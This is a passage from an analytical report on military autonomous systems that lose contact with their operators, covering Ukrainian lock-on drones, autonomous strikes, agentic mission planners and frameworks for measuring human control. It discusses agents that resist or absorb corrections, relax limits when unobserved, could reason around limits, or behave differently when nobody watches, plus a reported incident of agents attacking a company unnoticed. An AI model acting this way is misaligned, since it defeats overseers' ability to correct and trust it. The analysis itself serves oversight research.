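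Armies already hold people responsible without that kind of control. A colonel answers for a platoon she cannot see because she chose its mission and set its limits. Hepworth and colleagues argue that she can command a machine in the same way. She gives it a purpose and boundaries, has it repeat the mission back, and sends it only on the kind of task it has passed tests for. Her responsibility is clear before contact ends and doesn't depend on whether she could have intervened at the critical moment.

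In one fictional example, a ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If it has to take a detour that adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify her with a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it hasn't gone through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is on the detour and approves.

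The paper presents this as mission command working as it should, and most people would probably want the vehicle to do the same. But the case is convenient, because the soldier could die while the vehicle waited, the detour harms nobody, and the commander agrees in the end. The vehicle treats the loss of contact as a reason to relax its limits, which matter most when nobody can enforce them. If the detour had crossed a minefield or an area that another unit was about to shell, following the same reasoning could have killed the soldier.

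The Naval Postgraduate School's format can handle this because an order can give each constraint its own consequence. A commander could allow the vehicle to exceed the 5% limit while out of contact but forbid it from ever crossing the edge of the shelled area. The 2020 report makes a similar distinction in the pirate scenario, where some human checkpoints are soft and others strict.

### The reader of the order

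All these proposals assume that the machine will interpret the order as its author meant it. If its software follows fixed branches, that depends mostly on whether the programmers coded the order correctly. A model trained on examples may have learned a different meaning for the same words.

The order in the evacuation story shows how easily this could happen. The commander tells the vehicle to report a delay of more than 5% if it deviates from its route. Read literally, that doesn't cover a vehicle that slows down but stays on its route. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds a 2–3% delay, and it sensibly assumes that the limit applies. But another model, under the same order to put concealment before speed, could stop under the trees until dark without violating the order, and the soldier would bleed to death without the commander receiving a report.

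Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that complex surroundings make misinterpretation more likely and that nobody may be able to predict a system's actions in every circumstance. They imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere. The soldiers think it is fond of him, but a quirk in its training rewards has made it favor familiar signals. They also observe that researchers have concentrated on how well people understand machines, while machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined." This undercuts their own assessment, which upgrades shared understanding and commander's intent from partly to fully applicable to machines, based largely on a story they wrote.

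Having the machine repeat the order back would catch some mistakes. This works best when the machine describes what it would do in specific cases, since a model could recite "put concealment before speed" and still misapply it by stopping under the trees. But the commander would have to think of the right cases to ask about.

Brutzman and colleagues avoid most of the problem by keeping machine learning away from rules of engagement and the laws of war. They would use it, carefully, to help classify what the sensors detect. The drawback is that any detailed script is inflexible.

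A compromise would use a learned model before the silence and fixed logic during it. Corbett points to research in which software extracts tasks from written intent. If a model turned a commander's sentences into a formal order, she could read its branches, notice that nothing limited the time under the trees, and correct the order while she still had contact. The vessel would then carry out the order she had approved. Neither Corbett nor the Naval Postgraduate School has tested this combination, and it would work only if officers read the orders.

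A written order would also leave target recognition to learned models. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cutouts of wheels. The figure describes how well the image matches the model's training, and an enemy can build a decoy that matches. An order that permits attacks on trucks would then permit an attack on the cutouts, however carefully the commander had worded it.

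## Drones in Ukraine that continue after losing their signal

Drone pilots in Ukraine usually choose targets from live video, so software does not have to tell a real truck from a cardboard decoy. The most common weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with explosives that the pilot flies into the target. It depends on two radio signals, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries the video back.

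The pilot's link to the drone tends to fail near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. Jamming acts on the drone's receiver, so the pilot's commands get harder to pick out as the drone approaches the jammer. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, Ukrainian jamming sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck traveling at 60 kilometers per hour moves 33 to 50 meters.

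One remedy is to replace the radio with a cable. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, a Hungarian article, describes drones that unwind up to 20 kilometers of optical fiber, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fiber can cost $500 and takes up weight that could go to explosives, and Ukrainian units have followed it back to Russian launch sites. Qubit calls the technology a dead end, but a Ukrainian pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press expected fiber-optic drones to become more common. Fiber helps oversight because the pilot can keep control until impact.

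### From lock-on to impact

The other remedy is software that finishes an attack the pilot has started. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems of this kind. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN, which prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. The pilot then flies toward the target area while the screen displays the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If jamming pushes that figure toward zero, the pilot can turn on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction, and the drone may regain contact once it has flown past the jamming.

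Once there, the pilot looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and the software takes over steering. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly, for instance toward thinner armor. If the link fails, the software keeps steering until impact.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with similar functions that costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that a drone of this type memorizes an image of its target but cannot independently distinguish one target from another. Under US policy, such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous because it attacks only what an operator has selected.

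These drones fly without an operator only briefly. CSIS reports that recognition software once worked at about 300 meters from the target and now works at an average of one kilometer in combat, or two in good conditions. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, can operate by itself for up to three kilometers. If a drone flies at 100 kilometers per hour, for example, it covers 300 meters in 11 seconds, one kilometer in 36 seconds and three kilometers in 108 seconds.

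### Where the hit rates come from

News articles quote several figures on jamming and guidance, and their origins vary a lot.

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Ukraine loses about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming | RUSI, a British think tank, as relayed by Qubit without a date |
| FPV hit rates fell from 40–60% in good conditions in 2023 to below 20–30% in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024 | Qubit, which names no source |
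| Most FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, and those of highly skilled pilots 30–50% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, in a report based on interviews |

RUSI's figure of 10,000 drones lost a month is probably out of date. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, or roughly 165,000 a month, and if most FPV missions fail, monthly losses must have been far higher.

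Journalists repeat the figure in the last row most readily. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* traces it to the CSIS report, which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published in March 2025. Some of the people she interviewed make these systems, so the figure is closer to an informed estimate than a test result. Her report also describes the improvement as threefold to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20%. From 10% it would be sevenfold or eightfold, and for a highly skilled pilot it might be less than twofold.

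A "hit" here means the drone came down within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the drone struck the right object. The pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press had seen his unit test AI targeting and called it "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly, whereas manufacturers claim the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at 80 kilometers per hour. Few pilots are likely to have had much experience with such systems by then, because Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the number it built.

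Even so, a large improvement is plausible. Lock-on removes the need for a link during the part of the flight where pilots most often lose it, and CSIS reports that units can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones instead of the eight or nine they used to need. A force that is short of both drones and pilots has a strong reason to adopt it.

### What the security service said about Spiderweb

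In June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with FPV drones in Operation Spiderweb. One base was 4,300 kilometers from Ukraine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. In *We have the technology*, Winberg disagrees with people on social media who quickly credited AI with the success, because the SBU's own videos and details pointed to preplanned routes with GPS assistance and to pilots who steered the drones into the aircraft.

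Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* quotes a statement, taken from Politico, in which Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described a mix of "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention." The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically after they reached "a specifically designated target". Janes, a defense publisher, quotes the same passage but thinks operators probably took manual control for the final approach. An SBU source quoted in Ukrinform's *Source* stressed that operators controlled the drones remotely in real time.

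These accounts are compatible if pilots flew most of the drones to impact and a few completed their attacks without a pilot. The SBU, which ran the operation and is the source of this claim, doesn't say in its passage how many did this or what the AI did. Following a planned route to a designated target can require little more than an autopilot and some image matching. Spiderweb is therefore modest evidence that drones continued attacks on targets people had chosen, but it is no evidence that software chose an aircraft to destroy.

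### Drones that search for their own targets

Operators can also assign a drone an area and let it choose the target itself. Ukraine reportedly tried this near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that the force sent ten quadcopters and later flew piloted drones over the area, which found "a couple of soldiers, one truck." The story comes from a drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a press event, and it remains unconfirmed. If it is true, the later flights could count the dead but not show whether any of the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

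There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that the drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

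The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), and none of the half dozen in the group transmitted, which supports the conclusion that nobody was flying them. The claim about propane tanks depends on the investigators' reading of the drone's code. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

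Before the software made any choice, people had sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city and accepted that it would navigate between apartment buildings by itself. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the people by the wall.

Investigators could examine the code because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it. That is sensible in a war, but encryption would make it harder for an outsider to find out why a drone attacked the wrong target.

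A drone without an antenna has no link for an enemy to jam. Its own side decides before launch that it will stay silent for the whole flight, which also makes it harder to find. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reports the view of Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, that AI can make Russian strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence. Engineers developed onboard guidance largely to counter jamming, but it also lets a force attack under strict emissions control.

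### A Swedish drone and its human-drawn map

A Swedish demonstration in early 2026, using a munition from BAE Systems Bofors and AI from the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems, put more explicit limits on the search. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. It located several possible targets, ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

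The drone didn't need communications, but a pilot stood by to take over. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the software can complete such a mission, but little evidence of what happens when the software makes a mistake that nobody can correct. Tom's Hardware found no NATO procurement order and no use in combat.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the company's software running on a separate drone. The software estimates each object's position from its apparent size in the image and the known size of that type of vehicle, then scores all the objects with a formula and keeps a ranked list. If the chosen vehicle disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and keeps looking for it. The drone resumes the pursuit once it detects the vehicle again with enough confidence.

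Scaleout says that the estimated positions were within one to two meters of the true ones, and that the drone can switch to a higher-ranked target mid-mission without an operator. With the FPV systems in Ukraine, by contrast, the pilot chooses one particular vehicle. In the Swedish design, people choose the search area and how to score what the drone finds there, and the drone may attack a vehicle that none of them has seen.

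### How much autonomy there is in late 2026

In March 2025, Bondar wrote that autonomy, as the US military defines it, was not yet present on the battlefield. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), she judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in it, and groups of V2Us appear to coordinate using visual markings. Yet Defense Daily reports from a webinar that she thinks the technology for drones that operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

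Both judgments can be right, because a drone may be able to pick a propane tank without a pilot and still be too unreliable to replace pilots in general. In September 2026, Beskrestnov said Russia was ahead of Ukraine in using AI-powered drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Ukraine has tested its own self-targeting system in occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks.

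Operators remain necessary for most missions. An expert interviewed by UNN expects them to guide a drone to the target area even if it then searches alone, and warns that an error while a drone flies 200 kilometers on its own could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, wants a human to make the final decision, but her company's software can recognize a target and complete the approach after a long loss of communications. The human must then decide before the link fails, so the term "human in the loop" says little about how recent the decision was.

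### Seconds and hours without contact

For a drone with lock-on, the oversight gap is usually caused by the enemy and lasts less than two minutes. The realistic worry is that the drone will hit the wrong thing or person. The pilot may have misidentified the vehicle, the tracker may switch to a similar one beside it, or a medic may run up to the vehicle after the link has failed. Concealed misconduct is not a realistic worry because the software can steer and set off the warhead but has no reports to falsify and no other systems to tamper with.

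Longer searches increase this danger because the software has to judge every object it sees. Suppose that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target with probability *q*, and that *n* civilian vehicles come into view. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Civilian vehicles in view | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
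| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

The rates in the table are invented, and a drone that finds a real target early will pass fewer civilians. But the table shows much of the value of a human-drawn map, which can keep a drone away from roads where *n* is large. It also shows why a recognition rate that sounds excellent in a single test may be unacceptable over a town.

Drones with the same model tend to make the same errors. The defending side can also cause errors on purpose. People in Zaporizhzhia have set plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. That may protect the tanks, but a drone that ranks possible targets and has no minimum score for attacking could turn to the next object on its list.

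The operator's information also goes out of date during a long flight. At 100 kilometers per hour, the 200-kilometer flight in the UNN expert's example takes two hours, during which a column of trucks can leave and a line of refugees can take its place. The area, the deadline and the list of permitted targets then have to prevent the wrong strikes that a pilot in an FPV attack could prevent by looking. These risks don't depend on a more capable AI model, though a larger one with more tools would have more ways to fail.

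Review afterwards is also harder. Scaleout's drone stores its detections and sends them when a link is available. Tom's Hardware reports that in a separate test for the Swedish Air Force, a ground computer kept its own log while cut off and sent the most urgent items first when contact returned. A drone that explodes on its target loses any records it has not transmitted before impact, and a drone under radio silence may not transmit them.

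## General-purpose AI models on disconnected military platforms

In a closed test in central California, someone entered a short command into software from Scout AI, a US startup, and within minutes one of the company's drones blew up a truck. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* draws on what Scout AI's chief executive told Wired. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size) planned the strike. It delegated parts of the mission to models of about ten billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and its drones, and these models directed the driving and flying software. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. One drone received "computational clearance" to detonate on impact, and no person intervened during the attack.

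Scout AI took the kind of model used in civilian chatbots and retrained it to plan missions and interpret camera images. Such a general-purpose model can attempt many tasks, including some its developers never listed, whereas the lock-on software in a Ukrainian drone can only follow an image.

A February press release from Scout AI (2026) appears to describe the same test. According to the release, a commander stated the aim, and the software wrote a plan and submitted it for approval before acting. It then combined video and other data from all the vehicles, redirected supporting drones when one of them found the truck, and finished with a damage assessment. The company says a human operator stayed in the loop to supervise. Two months later, in a funding announcement, Scout AI called a strike by its agents "fully autonomous". Both descriptions can be true of one mission if the operator approved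 the plan and could step in afterward, but did not have to approve the attack itself.

### If the link had failed

Scout AI advertises that its software can work with degraded communications, but neither account of the test describes a lost link. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that models of this type take in video and a written instruction and produce commands for the robot. So if the link had failed, a drone that already had its instruction could probably have continued alone.

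If only the commander had lost contact, the large model could have kept running the mission and changing the plan, and she would have learned about the changes afterwards. If the vehicle and drones had lost contact with the large model, nothing would have updated the group's plan or combined what the drones saw. Each machine could still have followed its last instruction, and two drones might have attacked the same truck.

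Neither account explains where the clearance came from, so it is unclear whether the drone could have attacked without a link. A cut link would have stopped the attack if the large model issued the clearance, but the attack could have gone ahead if the drone's own model did. Scout AI also says the large model enforces limits on timing, priorities and operational authority across the fleet. Those limits would no longer apply to a drone that lost its link unless it carried its own copy of them.

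The system is only partly suited to radio silence. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* notes that the drones are meant to rely mainly on simple cameras, which emit nothing, rather than radar or lidar. But the large model needs a constant stream of video and other data, and any drone that sends this data could give away its position.

### Why the strongest models need a link

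The difference in size between Scout AI's models reflects a trade-off described in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy. The most capable models need computers that a small drone can't carry, so the drone has to reach them over a link that an enemy can jam. Models small enough to run on the drone don't need the link but are less capable.

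Memory is one limit on the size of the model a disconnected platform can run. If each parameter takes two bytes, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes and one with 10 billion needs 20. Engineers can compress the parameters to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, which reduces these figures to 50 and 5 gigabytes. The computer also needs memory for the calculations in progress. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that chips designed for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data center chips, which draw far more power than a small drone can supply. A bigger battery could supply more power but would make the drone heavier.

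GovAI finds that large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but that they are also too slow for many tasks in flight and have not proved reliable in changing conditions. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the decisions a battlefield requires, and neither kind yet matches a human pilot. GovAI therefore expects armed forces to mix the two approaches, with the most sophisticated autonomy coming first from computers outside the vehicle and from small numbers of large, expensive vehicles that carry their own computers.

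GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit aboard most drones. The estimate assumes that current hardware limits hold and that models keep getting more efficient at the recent rate. It covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, not whether the model would do the job well or fast enough.

The forecast also barely addresses who would supply the model. The leading US companies keep their models' parameters private, put little effort into adapting them to run outside data centers, and may refuse to place them on drones that an enemy could capture and copy. Developers can download open-weight models and run them anywhere, but according to GovAI, the best ones are Chinese. A US drone could therefore have the hardware for a frontier model before the Pentagon has one it is willing to install.

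By then, the best models in data centers will probably have improved too. A drone that loses its link would still switch to a weaker model, but this would matter less if the onboard model were good enough for its task.

### What silence takes away on different platforms

For now, a small drone that relies on a large model running on an outside computer loses both that model and its supervisor when the link drops. It must then handle surprises with a weaker onboard model and without outside help. Testers should therefore evaluate the onboard model by itself, because a trial with a working link would overstate how well the drone will perform during a silence. Before an ordered silence, planners can also have the large model work through likely problems and load the resulting instructions onto the drone.

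| Platform | What a silence removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone that uses an outside computer | The supervisor and the strongest model | A smaller onboard model |
| Large unmanned vessel with its own servers | The supervisor | The strongest model, with nobody aboard |
| Crewed ship or headquarters with its own servers | Supervision from outside | The strongest model and people who can watch it |

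Large unmanned vessels are the most worrying disconnected platforms, because the onboard agent keeps all its abilities while nobody can see how it uses them. If GovAI is right that sophisticated onboard autonomy will come first to large, expensive vehicles, this problem may arise well before small drones carry equally capable models.

On a crewed ship under radio silence, sailors can still read the AI agent's plans and switch off its server, but fleet headquarters, the developer's engineers and anyone ashore who watches for faults are cut off. That may be a small loss if the captain has assigned somebody to check the agent, but a large one if everybody aboard assumes the specialists ashore are doing so.

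Software updates stop as well. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, explains that a disconnected machine in his company's system keeps running its last approved model. This is a sensible default, but if engineers discover a dangerous fault and withdraw the model while the ship is out of contact, the ship will keep using it.

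### What an agent adds to older autonomy

New Atlas compares earlier autonomous systems to elaborate flowcharts, in which programmers specify each condition and response. With Scout AI's software, a commander can say "find the red vehicle" and leave the method to the agent, which might send another drone to scout if it cannot see the vehicle itself. This freedom makes the agent useful when a plan fails while it is out of contact, but also leaves more room for it to misread the order.

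The agent can also use tools that nobody programmed it to use. Scout AI says that its large model reads a vehicle's documentation and then writes commands in the format the vehicle accepts. An officer could add a new drone to the fleet without waiting for engineers to write an interface. But testers can't list everything the agent might do, because each piece of equipment it can reach adds more possible actions. Civilian versions of such models sometimes fail at online shopping. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs quotes, thinks the United States needs to pursue military AI to stay competitive but says it is difficult to verify that the models behave reliably.

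Scout AI's software also produces its own damage assessment, whereas people have to work out from other evidence what a one-way attack drone hit. This is true even of drones like Russia's V2U, which Bondar thinks selects targets without an operator. If Scout AI's software mistook a bread van for a missile carrier, its assessment could repeat the mistake, and after a period without communications the commander might have no other account. Requiring the agent to attach the original images would better protect the commander, because another analyst could examine them.

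### Six ways to lose control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) identifies six failures that can weaken human control over military AI agents. None of them requires deliberate deception by the agent, which is a separate danger.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information |
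| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans in a way that barely changes its behavior |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo |
| State divergence | The agent's situation and plans drift away from the operator's picture of them |
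| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behavior makes the others defensive, which makes them look odd too, until the group stops responding to people |

During a complete communications shutdown, no corrections reach an agent, so nobody can discover that it absorbs or resists them until contact returns. Under listening silence, an operator can send a correction but cannot see whether it changed anything.

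Silence most directly causes state divergence. Suppose an agent in a battalion's command vehicle is managing supply trucks when the battalion goes silent for six hours. Brigade headquarters believes the trucks are on the northern road with fuel for Company A. In the second hour, a driver tells the battalion that a bridge is down. The agent sends the trucks south, promises the fuel to Company B, which is now closer, and borrows two vehicles from the medics to make up time. Each step is reasonable. When contact resumes, brigade orders the agent to hold the trucks at the bridge. No trucks are near the bridge, so the agent has to guess whether brigade wants them stopped where they are or sent back north.

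Sahoo describes such corrections as incoherent in the agent's context and says that the "loop" in "human in the loop" then becomes fiction. The operator is present and giving orders, but those orders concern a situation that no longer exists. The agent's understanding of what its superiors want may be just as outdated, for example if brigade has since learned of an enemy advance in the south.

He proposes regular checkpoints at which the agent sends a short summary of its beliefs, plan, commitments, what has changed and its next steps, and the operator confirms or corrects it. The agent also starts an extra checkpoint when its situation has changed a lot. If a checkpoint fails, the agent may take only conservative, reversible actions until it and the operator have caught up with each other.

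Checkpoint reporting works poorly under an ordered silence. The agent is not allowed to transmit its summary, so it would lose most of its freedom at the first missed checkpoint even though nothing had gone wrong. Reporting every major change would also break the silence. Planners could schedule checkpoints during the reporting windows and have the agent compress its summaries to keep transmissions short.

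Under listening silence, the agent can receive but not transmit, which allows a partial check between full checkpoints. Headquarters could broadcast its own picture of the situation, and the agent could compare this with what it knows and restrict its actions where the two differ in an important way. In the example, a broadcast that placed the trucks on the northern road would have shown the agent that brigade's information was out of date before it borrowed the medics' vehicles. The agent would still have to recognize which differences mattered.

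"Reversible" is also hard to define as a limit. Trucks that wait at a crossroads can drive on later, but Company A may have run out of fuel by then.

### A score for the quality of control

Sahoo combines measures of all six failures into a Control Quality Score. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the score at time *t* is the lowest of them:

CQS(t) = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

He uses the minimum because a good result on one measure cannot make up for lost control on another. With an average, an agent that obeyed every correction but had not reported for a day could still get a respectable score.

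| Part of the score | How it is calculated | During a complete loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| n₁: interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between intended and actual meaning over a set of orders | Keeps its last value |
| n₂: correction | Actual change in behavior divided by intended change, relative to a target and capped at 1 | No corrections to measure |
| n₃: beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and operator's confidence in any key assessment, relative to a maximum | The operator's side is out of date |
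| n₄: irreversibility | 1 minus the share of the agent's irreversibility budget already spent | The vehicle can still measure it |
| n₅: freshness | 1 minus the time since the last successful checkpoint, relative to a maximum | Falls steadily to 0 |
| n₆: group | Share of agents that answered the latest test command correctly and are following their confirmed orders | No answers reach headquarters |

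Above 0.8, the agent operates normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, its supervisors watch it more closely, and below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it may do little more than protect itself and hold position, and needs authorization for each action. Below 0.2, it goes into a preset safe state, such as returning to base or powering down. Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce these limits, so that the agent can't reason its way around them. A vehicle out of contact would have to carry that software.

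When the link fails, the score becomes mostly a clock. Suppose the maximum time between checkpoints is 60 minutes and the other measures keep high values. The score falls below 0.8 after 12 minutes, 0.6 after 24, 0.4 after 36 and 0.2 after 48. In general, it reaches a level *c* after this share of the maximum time:

1 − c

To keep an agent unrestricted through a six-hour silence, a commander would therefore need to set the maximum to 15 hours, since 40% of 15 is six. She would also have to suspend the missed-checkpoint rule, which with 15-minute intervals would restrict the agent long before the score did. But if she always used those settings, the agent would also run unrestricted for six hours after an unexpected failure. The framework needs one setting for planned silences and a stricter one for everything else.

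The score can also mislead headquarters. Sahoo has supervisors send small test commands, which look like ordinary orders, to see whether agents still respond. A drone under listening silence could receive such a command and obey it without replying, so headquarters would count it as unresponsive. If the whole group was silent, the score would be zero even though every drone was behaving correctly.

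As with Oktenli's permission rules, an enemy could jam the link until the agents restrict themselves. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. That makes it harder for the enemy to predict when an agent will stop, but long enough jamming will still stop it.

The irreversibility budget works better during a loss of communications because it needs no link. Each action adds a score, from 0 for something like reading a database to 1 for something like transmitting permission to release a weapon. When the total reaches the budget, the agent must pause and ask a person for more. An agent that is out of contact can't ask, so the budget becomes a fixed limit.

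That limit has to be set carefully. In Sahoo's example, each drone has a budget of 5.0. If all its other measures stayed high, a drone could take two actions of the most serious kind and still score 0.6, which would leave it free to take a third. Restrictions would begin only after the third, when the score fell to 0.4. For a weapon, banning certain actions outright would be safer than setting a budget.

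Nobody has yet shown that the score works in practice. Sahoo illustrates it with an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false data, but the link never fails. The numbers also don't quite follow the formula. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 becomes a measure of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At 28 minutes, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at that point would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, on the boundary of a stricter level. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration with real data and that the monitoring could overload the operator.

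The framework's review requirement would be valuable even without a reliable score. Whenever the score falls below 0.6, the framework requires a review to reconstruct events from the agent's logs and determine who was responsible. A long silence would trigger this review automatically, but US weapons policy has no such trigger.

### What armed forces have bought or tried

There is little public evidence that armed forces use general-purpose agents without a link, and most of it comes from companies that sell them.

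US Army officials have spoken more openly about agents that help staff. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, describes an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both are examples of military agents in use, but for office work rather than operations out of contact.

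The closest thing to an official step toward disconnected use is the US Navy's reported authorization of EdgeRunner OS, made by the US company EdgeRunner AI, whose software runs on local computers. Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026), a Polish article, reports that the software may handle data classified up to Secret and has been added to the Navy department's register of approved applications. The article refers to the company's announcements and does not quote the Navy. Even if the report is accurate, permission to run the software does not show that the Navy has bought it or that a ship has used it during radio silence.

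The US Army has gone further with the same company, by the company's account. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* announces an open-weight language model that the two developed together for computers with no outside connection. The company says it cut error rates by up to 37% on six Army tests. The partners created those tests for the project, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform in the field. The model answers questions and handles text, but it would need more software to act as an agent.

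Other companies have announced products without naming a military buyer. BigBear.ai sells a device that runs models locally on data up to Top Secret, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) describes packages of agents for particular military roles and a small computer for use in the field, which Legion showed at a trade event for special operations forces. The US Marines are interested in networks that would keep AI tools running when the cloud is unavailable, according to Tucker's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026).

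Scout AI is the clearest case of a company building armed agents of this kind. It says it booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year. Jacobs reports that the company holds four contracts and expects its system to need at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy. The contracts show that the Pentagon is willing to pay for the work, but not that any unit has the system.

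*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, August 2026) supports a cautious reading. It finds that the US military mostly uses narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still depend heavily on pilots. Steckler works at GovAI, so his agreement with GovAI's drone paper is not independent confirmation. He also warns that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI.

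The disconnected systems closest to service are therefore assistants on a laptop or a ship's server, where the user can check the answers. Agents that direct armed vehicles with nobody nearby are further from service.

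## How AI agents have behaved when supervision was absent or ineffective

Company tests suggest that a general-purpose agent can run an armed mission, but they show little about how such an agent behaves when nobody can see it. The closest evidence comes from civilian laboratories, where researchers have told models that somebody is or isn't monitoring them and compared the results. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents also attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI knew. None of this happened under ordered radio silence, so only part of it applies to a silent drone or ship.

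### What an agent knows about its observers

People who know others are watching them tend to act more carefully, and people who are told that nobody is watching may doubt it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that neither effect can arise in a model whose instructions never mention an observer, because the model has no belief about one.

An agent ordered to keep radio silence for six hours knows that its supervisors won't be watching. If an enemy jams the link instead, and the software doesn't report the link's status to the model, the agent reads the same text as before, so it has no new reason to act differently. An agent inclined to misbehave could therefore be riskier under ordered silence than under jamming, even though its supervisors can't watch it in either case. A jammed agent that checks for messages and finds none could still work out that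 it is unsupervised.

Whether an agent thinks anyone is watching is also separate from whether it thinks the situation is real.

| | The agent takes the situation as real | The agent takes it as a test |
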